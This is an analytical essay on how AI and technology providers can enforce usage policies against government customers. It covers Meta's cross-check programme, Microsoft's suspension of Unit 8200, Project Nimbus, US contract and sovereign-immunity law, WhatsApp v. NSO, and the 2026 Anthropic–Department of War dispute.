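Meta ran a programme called cross-check that gave posts by prominent Facebook and Instagram users extra review before removing them. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions independently, found that these reviews took more than five days on average. A post that broke the rules could stay up during that time, when most people were likely to see it. Meta accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but declined to mark publicly which accounts had this protection. The exceptions that AI providers grant to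 government customers are similarly hard for outsiders to see.

Meta suspended Trump in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension that May but objected that Meta had set no end date. It said that the same rules should apply to all users, but recognised that a head of state can have more power to cause harm. Meta changed the penalty to two years, stopped presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy, and let Trump back in early 2023.

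Meta still made allowances for leaders after that. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Meta's staff decided the video broke the company's rules but left it up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen for six months. Cambodia responded by barring the Board's members from the country. Meta took the video down but refused to suspend him, saying its rules did not support it.

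Trump had meanwhile sued Meta, Twitter (now X) and YouTube for suspending him. His case looked weak, and a federal judge dismissed the suit against Twitter in 2022 because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and Twitter was a private company. All three companies still settled after he won back the presidency.

| Company | Settlement in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January | $25 million |
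| X | February | About $10 million |
| YouTube | September | $24.5 million |

The settlements set no legal precedent, and the sums were small for these companies. Meta took in $25 million about every 80 minutes in 2024. The timing of the settlements is more worrying for an AI provider, because a company that suspends a leader may have to deal with that person years later, when they control the agencies that regulate it.

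### Public posts and private prompts

The usual argument for leniency is that voters should see what their leaders say. Cambodians who watched Hun Sen's speech learned that their prime minister was prepared to threaten his opponents with violence, which is useful to know before an election. If Meta removes such a speech, it may hide the threat from the people best able to punish him for it.

The opposing argument is that a leader's words can do more damage than an ordinary user's. An ordinary user who threatens the opposition may frighten a few people, but a prime minister commands the police and has supporters who may take the threat as an instruction. On this view, a platform should act faster against leaders, but cross-check slowed action against them.

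The argument for leniency is much weaker when a leader uses a model in private. A prompt has no audience, so voters lose no information if the model refuses it. If Hun Sen had asked a model to write his threats and the model had refused, he could still have made the speech, and Cambodians could still have judged him by it. The argument about harm still applies, because a leader who gets a list of critics from a model can pass it to the police without voters knowing.

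Some leniency is appropriate in private use. A provider that stopped one party's leader from drafting speeches while helping a rival would be interfering in an election, which is a good reason to penalise particular conduct regardless of party. Voters might also want to know what their leaders ask a model to do, which is a reason to disclose serious breaches. A provider can do that and still close the account.

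AI images fall between the two cases because someone makes them privately and a leader then publishes them. X could reasonably leave the altered arrest photograph up, perhaps with a label, so that Americans could see what their government was publishing. X's decision would give Google no reason to let the same user make another one.

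## Suspending a government customer or suing it

Probably the best-documented case of a technology company cutting off a government customer for breaking its rules came in September 2025, when Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, and Microsoft's terms forbade using the services for mass surveillance of civilians.

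### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner, reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data centre in the Netherlands. The system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and officers could replay and analyse them.

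According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, a preliminary review had already "cleared" Microsoft of assisting Israel in the war. Nine days after the Guardian report, Microsoft (2025) announced another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation.

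On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Data on storage use can't show whose voices are in a recording, and Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

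Microsoft also gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. In practice, this put much of the burden of proof on the customer. A provider that cannot read prompts on a classified network could, in principle, act on the same kind of evidence (invoices, emails and a credible news report). It would still need the contractual right and the technical means to suspend access, and Anthropic lacks the technical means on Claude Gov.

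The suspension was narrow. Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI tools such as translation, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The suspension also came late, about seven weeks after the Guardian report. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

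Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described Microsoft's action as a private "kill switch" that can limit state surveillance. The description fits the processing tools that Microsoft turned off, but not the recordings, which the unit could copy elsewhere. An agency would find a language model somewhat harder to replace mid-project, but it would keep any profiles of protesters it had already saved.

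Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft headquarters had sent investigators to Israel to examine how the local office dealt with the ministry. They were looking into a claim that local management had not been fully open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. The office's head, Alon Haimovich, then left, as did several managers in its governance department. A sales office that depends on a government's business has an obvious incentive not to ask many questions about what that government is doing.

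Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, with its factual findings unchanged. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) lists the new measures, which include stricter review before Microsoft signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Microsoft will also change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments, who may know what a customer is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters. The Decoder pointed out that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel.

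Microsoft probably lost some business because of the decision. Its contract with the ministry was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. By one estimate, defence units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. But some of this would have happened anyway, because Microsoft had lost a large government tender to those two companies in 2021. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) also reported that civilian ministries were leaving for Amazon and Google.

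### The Nimbus contract

That tender was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud and AI services that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Israeli officials drafting the contract worried that a supplier might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to that customer. An October 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian* described how the officials addressed this risk, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations.

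The contract reportedly bars the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted it would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. A Finance Ministry analysis said Israel could use any service as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms are close to the "all lawful uses" clause that the Department of War later wanted, but they also remove the supplier's right to suspend service. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they accepted these terms.

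The officials also prepared for foreign courts that might order a company to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to say so. The company would reportedly have to send Israel a coded payment based on the dialling code of the court's country (1,000 shekels for the United States). The Finance Ministry denied compelling companies to break the law.

The contract remains confidential. Google said it had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no visibility into its customers' workloads. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, which, if the leaked documents are accurate, could not lawfully do what Microsoft had done.

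### Contractors for US law enforcement

In the same month that Microsoft acted, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with US federal law enforcement. The contractors wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials said Anthropic's policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude.

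In this case, Anthropic refused to change a rule. Neither official said that an agency had broken the policy or that Anthropic had suspended anyone. The officials spoke anonymously for an administration that was already hostile to Anthropic, and the company declined to comment, so it isn't clear what the contractors wanted to do. The refusals mattered to the contractors because, in some cases, Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

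The officials complained that Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" and worried that it enforced its policy selectively, based on politics. The first complaint is reasonable, because a contractor needs to know before it bids whether, say, searching a suspect's public posts counts as surveillance. An example of Anthropic allowing one agency something it had refused another would have supported the worry about selective enforcement, but the officials gave none.

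Albergotti compared Claude with Excel, which an agency can use to track weapons or pencils without asking Microsoft. That is true of a program on an agency's own computer. But eight days after the article's date, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 under terms that apply to all its cloud customers. The relevant difference seems to be whether the supplier keeps running the product after selling it.

### When a US agency breaks the terms

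Suppose a federal law enforcement agency buys access to a model under a contract that forbids profiling protesters. A newspaper then publishes internal emails showing that the agency has profiled 3,000 of them. Federal contract law makes it risky for the provider to close the agency's account the way it would close any other customer's.

The provider first has to check that its usage policy is part of the contract. There is a good chance that it is if the agency bought a standard product. For over thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and such purchases traditionally use the seller's terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) relies on this tradition to argue that Anthropic's restrictions were normal commercial terms.

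But federal rules remove some of a seller's terms. A final rule from the General Services Administration (GSA, 2018) gave its list of unenforceable clauses precedence over a commercial supplier's agreement. The list includes automatic renewal and disputes under state law. It does not include limits on what a customer may use a product for, so a ban on profiling protesters could survive. GSA's new AI clause, where it applies, would override the ban if the two conflicted.

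GSA's standard wording forbids a supplier to revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the agency has breached the agreement must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime. According to a Federal Register notice about commercial supplier agreements, this is because the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires a particular process for disputes, including those about termination, and the standard disputes clause requires contractors to "proceed diligently" until a dispute is resolved.

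The usage policy may therefore remain binding while the provider loses its usual way of enforcing it. To avoid this, the parties can write a right to suspend into the contract, as OpenAI says it did with its right to terminate. A provider can also argue that the government's breach was serious enough to release the provider from its duties. If a court later disagreed, the provider would be in breach, and the agency could end the contract for cause. GSA's June draft would have required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

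A contractor that believes a U.S. agency broke a promise in their contract sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency, so the agency itself makes the first decision. The contractor must certify any claim above $100,000. If the officer rejects the claim or doesn't answer in time, the contractor can go to a board of contract appeals within 90 days of the decision, or sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. One board handles defence contracts and another handles most civilian ones.

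The usual remedy in a contract suit is money, which suits a builder the government has not paid but does little for a provider that objects to surveillance. Contract damages compensate the claimant for its own loss, and the provider in this example has lost almost nothing, since the agency paid in full for every profile. The protesters suffered the harm, but they are not parties to the contract. The provider could claim that it lost other customers because of the news, though it would struggle to prove how many.

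A board or the Court of Federal Claims can sometimes rule on what a contract means without awarding money. A ruling that the ban covered these profiles would be more useful to the provider than a small payment. But neither the board nor the court normally orders an agency to stop doing something, and ordinary federal courts generally do not hear contract claims against the government. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War challenge official decisions to exclude the company, not a breach of its terms.

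Under the standard clause for commercial purchases, the government, unlike the provider, may terminate a contract for its own convenience at any time. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of ending the contract, but not for the profit the provider expected. Even if the provider won its argument about the profiles, the agency could end the contract and buy a model with fewer restrictions.

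TechNet argued that contractors work with the government because it offers stable rules and legal channels for disputes, and that the Department of War ignored them in Anthropic's case. The department did bypass the usual channels, but they would not have resolved the disagreement, because the disputes process is for settling what an existing contract requires and Anthropic and the department were arguing about the terms of the next one.

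Their July 2025 agreement may not have come under these rules, because it was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that defence agencies use for prototypes. The Contract Disputes Act does not automatically apply to these agreements, so the parties' rights depend mostly on the terms they agreed. A provider could therefore negotiate a right to suspend the customer that GSA's standard wording would deny it.

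### Why copyright gives little extra help

A software company whose customer breaks a licence can often sue for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract, and a court may order the customer to stop infringing. 28 U.S.C. § 1498 rules out such an order against the US government. The copyright owner can sue only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same limit protects a contractor that infringes with the government's authorisation.

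Suing a government customer can recover little money. The German company Bitmanagement sold 3D-mapping software to the US Navy through a reseller, and the Navy then copied it onto more than 400,000 computers. In 2021 a federal appeals court held the Navy liable because it had failed to track use of the program as the parties had agreed. The Court of Federal Claims awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, based largely on how few people had used the software, and the appeals court upheld the award in 2025.

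An AI provider would find it hard to prove that a government customer infringed its copyright. An agency that sends prompts to a model on the provider's servers doesn't copy the model. An agency that runs the model on a classified network does hold a copy, but courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights. Some courts also distinguish between copying without permission and breaking a promise about how to use a permitted copy. Using a properly licensed model to profile protesters looks like a broken promise, which falls under contract law.

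### How a chain of contractors weakens the claim

Bitmanagement sued over copyright partly because it had no contract with the Navy, whose agreement was with the reseller. The Contract Disputes Act likewise gives rights only to contractors, and a company further down the supply chain usually isn't one.

Suppose the law enforcement agency in the earlier example bought its case-management system from a defence contractor. The contractor got Claude through a cloud company, which had its own agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could notify the cloud company of a breach, and the cloud company could notify the contractor, but normally only the contractor could bring a claim against the agency. The contractor could sponsor a claim on Anthropic's behalf, but it may be reluctant to do so if it hopes to win the agency's next order or helped to build the profiles.

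Software companies have argued that the licence an agency accepts is itself a contract with them. Avue Technologies, which makes personnel software, sold the Food and Drug Administration a subscription through a reseller and later accused the agency of breaching its licence. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the board hearing the case had been wrong to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction, and sent it back to decide whether the licence was a government contract. A provider might be able to use the same argument if it could show that an agency had accepted its usage policy, but the appeals court ruled only that Avue's claim could be heard.

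Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained that GSA's June draft would apply to model developers, operators and others who may have no direct contract with the government. A developer could therefore owe the government duties about data and incident reporting without gaining a right to bring claims against it. Writing about the March draft, the law firm Baker Botts described a contractor bound to a model provider by a click-through agreement it could not negotiate, while the government's clause overrode that provider's terms. If the agency profiled protesters, the government contract might require the contractor to allow it, while the provider's terms might require the contractor to prevent it.

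| How the agency gets the model | Who can bring a claim against it | Where the claim goes | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct procurement contract | The provider | Contracting officer, then a board or the Court of Federal Claims | Money, or sometimes a ruling on what the contract means |
| Reseller or defence contractor | The reseller or contractor (the provider only if it can show its own contract with the agency) | The same | The same, if the contractor is willing to claim |
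| "Other transaction" agreement | The provider | Mostly as the agreement says | Mostly as the agreement says |
| Any route, if the agency infringed copyright | The copyright owner | Court of Federal Claims | Money only |

When an agency gets the model through a cloud company or a contractor, the provider can enforce its terms against that company under ordinary commercial law, and perhaps cut off its access. This might stop the agency's use sooner than any claim against the agency, but it could also remove the model from hospitals and banks that the contractor also serves.

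### Suing a foreign state

A provider that sues a foreign government in the United States has to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not normally judge another state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states immune unless an exception applies. The most useful exception for a provider covers commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

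Courts judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. The Supreme Court said in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that even a contract to buy bullets is commercial, because private companies also buy goods under contracts. A foreign interior ministry that subscribed to Claude would be engaged in commercial activity, even if it wanted the model for police work.

The provider's claim also has to be based on that commercial activity. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American who had worked at a Saudi hospital said that police had detained and tortured him after he reported safety problems there. Hiring him was commercial, but the Supreme Court held that his claim was based on the police's conduct, which was sovereign. If the ministry failed to pay for Claude, the provider's claim would clearly be based on the purchase. If the ministry used Claude to find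 and arrest protesters, the ministry would argue that the claim was really based on policing. The provider would answer that it was suing over a broken promise in a sales contract, which seems the better argument as long as its claim doesn't rely on the arrests.

A provider with enough bargaining power can also get a state to waive immunity in the contract or agree to arbitration, but Nimbus suggests that the government may have more bargaining power than the provider. Collecting the money is also difficult, because a foreign state's property has its own immunity and US law gives particular protection to military property.

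### WhatsApp and NSO Group

A company that works for a state is much easier to sue than the state itself. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that lets government agencies read a phone's contents. In October 2019, Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in California for using WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp claimed that NSO had broken its terms of service and US and Californian laws against hacking.

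NSO argued that it shared its foreign government customers' immunity because it acted on their behalf. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 2021. It held that the 1976 act determines which entities can claim a foreign state's immunity, and that a private company like NSO is not one of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable on the hacking claims and for breach of contract. NSO's staff had needed WhatsApp accounts to develop and test their attacks, and anyone who opened an account accepted terms that banned reverse engineering and harmful code. These standard terms were enough to bind a government's supplier without a negotiated contract.

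The sums and the injunction came later:

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attacks, and about $167 million in punitive damages |
| October 2025 | Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the first sum, about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp |

Hamilton thought there had been too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct bad enough for a higher ratio. The injunction may have mattered more to NSO than the money, since the company had told her that such an order could put it out of business. NSO appealed.

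An AI provider could bring a contract claim like WhatsApp's against a firm such as STOIC or Comm&Sense, which OpenAI banned for running covert campaigns, but the damages would probably be modest. WhatsApp's punitive damages depended on its hacking claims, because California law does not allow them for breach of contract alone. A contractor who uses its own account to ask ChatGPT for fake comments has not hacked anything. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break the main federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

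If a provider revokes a contractor's access and the contractor returns through new accounts, the contractor no longer has permission to use the service. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2016, in Facebook's suit against a company that kept collecting data from its site after receiving a cease and desist letter. OpenAI might therefore have had a stronger case over Comm&Sense's apparent attempts to return than over the original comments.

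WhatsApp also needed more than five years to go from complaint to verdict, even with Meta's money behind it. It could investigate the attacks because they had passed through its servers. The governments that bought Pegasus were not defendants, and they could look for another supplier during the case.

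## How the US government answered Anthropic's refusal

A provider that sues a government for breaking a usage rule may wait years for a modest award, while the government can retaliate within days. The best evidence of how a government might retaliate comes from the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, although Anthropic had only refused to give up two of its rules and never accused the department of breaking one. Within a week of the refusal, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

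### From private talks to a public quarrel

The talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025 and moved slowly. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December helped set them back, and that Michael wrote to him on 14 January after weeks of delay.

Both sides soon made their case in public as well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a long essay Amodei published in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. He discussed the subject again in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The private negotiations stayed respectful, though both men mentioned the "noise" around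 them and Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials".

In mid-February, officials began to make threats through the press. A senior administration official told Axios that it was unclear what would count as mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official said it was unworkable to negotiate each use with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one. "Everything's on the table", the official said, including ending the partnership, but there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

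Amodei was offering much the same thing, having told the department that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier. At this stage, the dispute could still have ended as an ordinary lost contract. It didn't, perhaps partly because some officials wanted a fight. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites a source who said that senior defence officials had long been losing patience with the company and were glad of "the opportunity to pick a public fight". This is one anonymous account, but it fits what the department did two weeks later.

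### The question about a military operation

The department also had a grievance about a particular operation. US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Michael later said in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during an operation when speaking to a company that supplies the department with operational support software. This was probably the Maduro raid, but the court's summary of the declaration does not identify the operation.

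In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations", which he treated as a further sign of hostility. Amodei had told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to its tools being used in that situation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record what the executive had asked. The executive might have doubted that Claude could do the task reliably, or might have had a legal or moral concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

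Michael's own memorandum also makes the episode hard to describe as enforcement. He wrote that the terms of Anthropic's contract with the department's prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use. If so, Anthropic had no breach of its usage policy to punish. An officer might still worry that a supplier who asks questions after one operation will object before the next, although Anthropic could not have acted on an objection once the department had installed the model.

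### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. At the end of the meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" (news reports gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m.).

He threatened that the department might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He also threatened that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

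Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War (Bloomberg, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026). It lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and fill them before other orders. In a typical case, the first Trump administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get companies to make more medical supplies (Fortune, 2026). In such cases the government wants more of something or wants it sooner, whereas Hegseth already had Claude and wanted to change the terms on which he could use it. A senior Pentagon official told Michigan Public (2026) that the law would make Anthropic allow military use of its tools "if they want to or not".

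It is unclear whether the law could do this. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. The department might have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov without the two bans, or to retrain Claude so that it refused less. AllMind, a news site, suggests in its summary of the legal commentary that the first demand may be defensible. The second looks more like an order to create a new product, and it might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

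A legal expert quoted in Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Issues Friday Deadline to AI Company Amid Cold War-Era Law Threat* said neither demand had a precedent, because the government had never used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or "to dictate its terms of service". Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, also objected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the law to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

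The two threats contradicted each other. To use the Defense Production Act, the department would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security, while a designation treats the supplier as a danger to it. Anthropic would lose customers under a designation but could keep its rules, whereas an order under the Act would have kept the department as a customer and forced Anthropic to permit uses it had ruled out.

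Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted, and that some uses were beyond what current AI can "safely and reliably do". His refusal left the department with the same model and two restrictions it had worked under for two years. He did not suspend the department, warn it or accuse it of anything.

### Seven days in February and March

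At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". In the same post, he ordered the company to keep supplying its products during the phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

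A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. A caterer that served meals on an army base and used Claude to write its invoices would have had to give up Claude or the army work. The same day, Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose this restriction, McNamee reported for the Australian news site Capital Brief.

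The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, the next working day. The only earlier document the department produced in support was a vendor's due diligence report from 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that were stricter than the law.
2. It asked for a role in approving operations.
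3. It used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

Anthropic denies the second of these. None of the four involved tampering with a model, and at least the last two were statements Anthropic had made.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under Section 3252, a procurement law, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. The letter was much narrower than his post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces, so a caterer, for example, could have kept using Claude. The department also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

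Michael was meanwhile still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei about the company's latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

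On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also required the components to write the prohibition into current and future defence contracts.

### Agencies and customers

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's directive within hours or days, although they had played no part in the dispute. Eight ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products: the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Another five took steps that the court considered interim: Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Including the Department of War, the total was 14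 agencies.

Some agencies did more than switch off a chatbot. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", including work where it was a subcontractor. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model. A provider that refuses one agency's terms can therefore lose business with agencies that had accepted those terms.

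More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It said this would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The court suspended the measures on 26 March, so much of the loss never had time to occur.

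The direct agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that Bloomberg valued at $380 billion, and the threat of losing it had not changed Amodei's mind. The government's other measures put at least ten times as much at risk.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department "just hours after" the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune. Hegseth had correctly told Amodei that the department had other vendors to choose from. But signing the agreement did not put a working OpenAI model into the department's systems.

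Ticong (2026) reported in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven system, which helped identify and rank targets. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in those operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

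Replacing Claude is slow, according to Scientific American, because the department has to remove each integration separately and the new model must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One expert said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so people who have learned Claude's will have to learn the new model's. The phase-out period allowed the department to keep using Claude. But its reliance on the model during a war is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage it.

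In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven work had moved months earlier. The court's injunction had suspended the removal order by September, but it left the department free to change suppliers.

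Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. Michael had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is not really between models.

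Michael also said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A department with several suppliers can drop one more easily, which gives a provider less leverage to enforce a rule. Such a department also has less reason to punish a provider that leaves, since it can use another model the next day.

### The government still wanted Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive".

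News reports from around that time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. They also said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier.

This did not settle the government's position. In June, agencies were asking for Mythos, but the White House had not said whether they could use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The next day, an official was reported as saying that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems during an exercise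 in which testers acted as attackers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

In late June, Anthropic and the administration ended another dispute, apparently over access to the company's Fable model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke publicly about Anthropic in early September. A day later, Michael posted on X that the company remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Different parts of the government were pursuing different policies towards the company.

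Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported a further warning that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't measure actual losses. But they do suggest that a designation can continue to harm a company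 after it wins in court, because a cautious customer may not want to wait for the last appeal.

As December 2026 approached, Anthropic therefore had almost no classified work left at the department, and one designation was still in force. It was also applying to list on Nasdaq and had been in frequent contact with several agencies about Mythos, at least until the summer.

### What enforcement might cost

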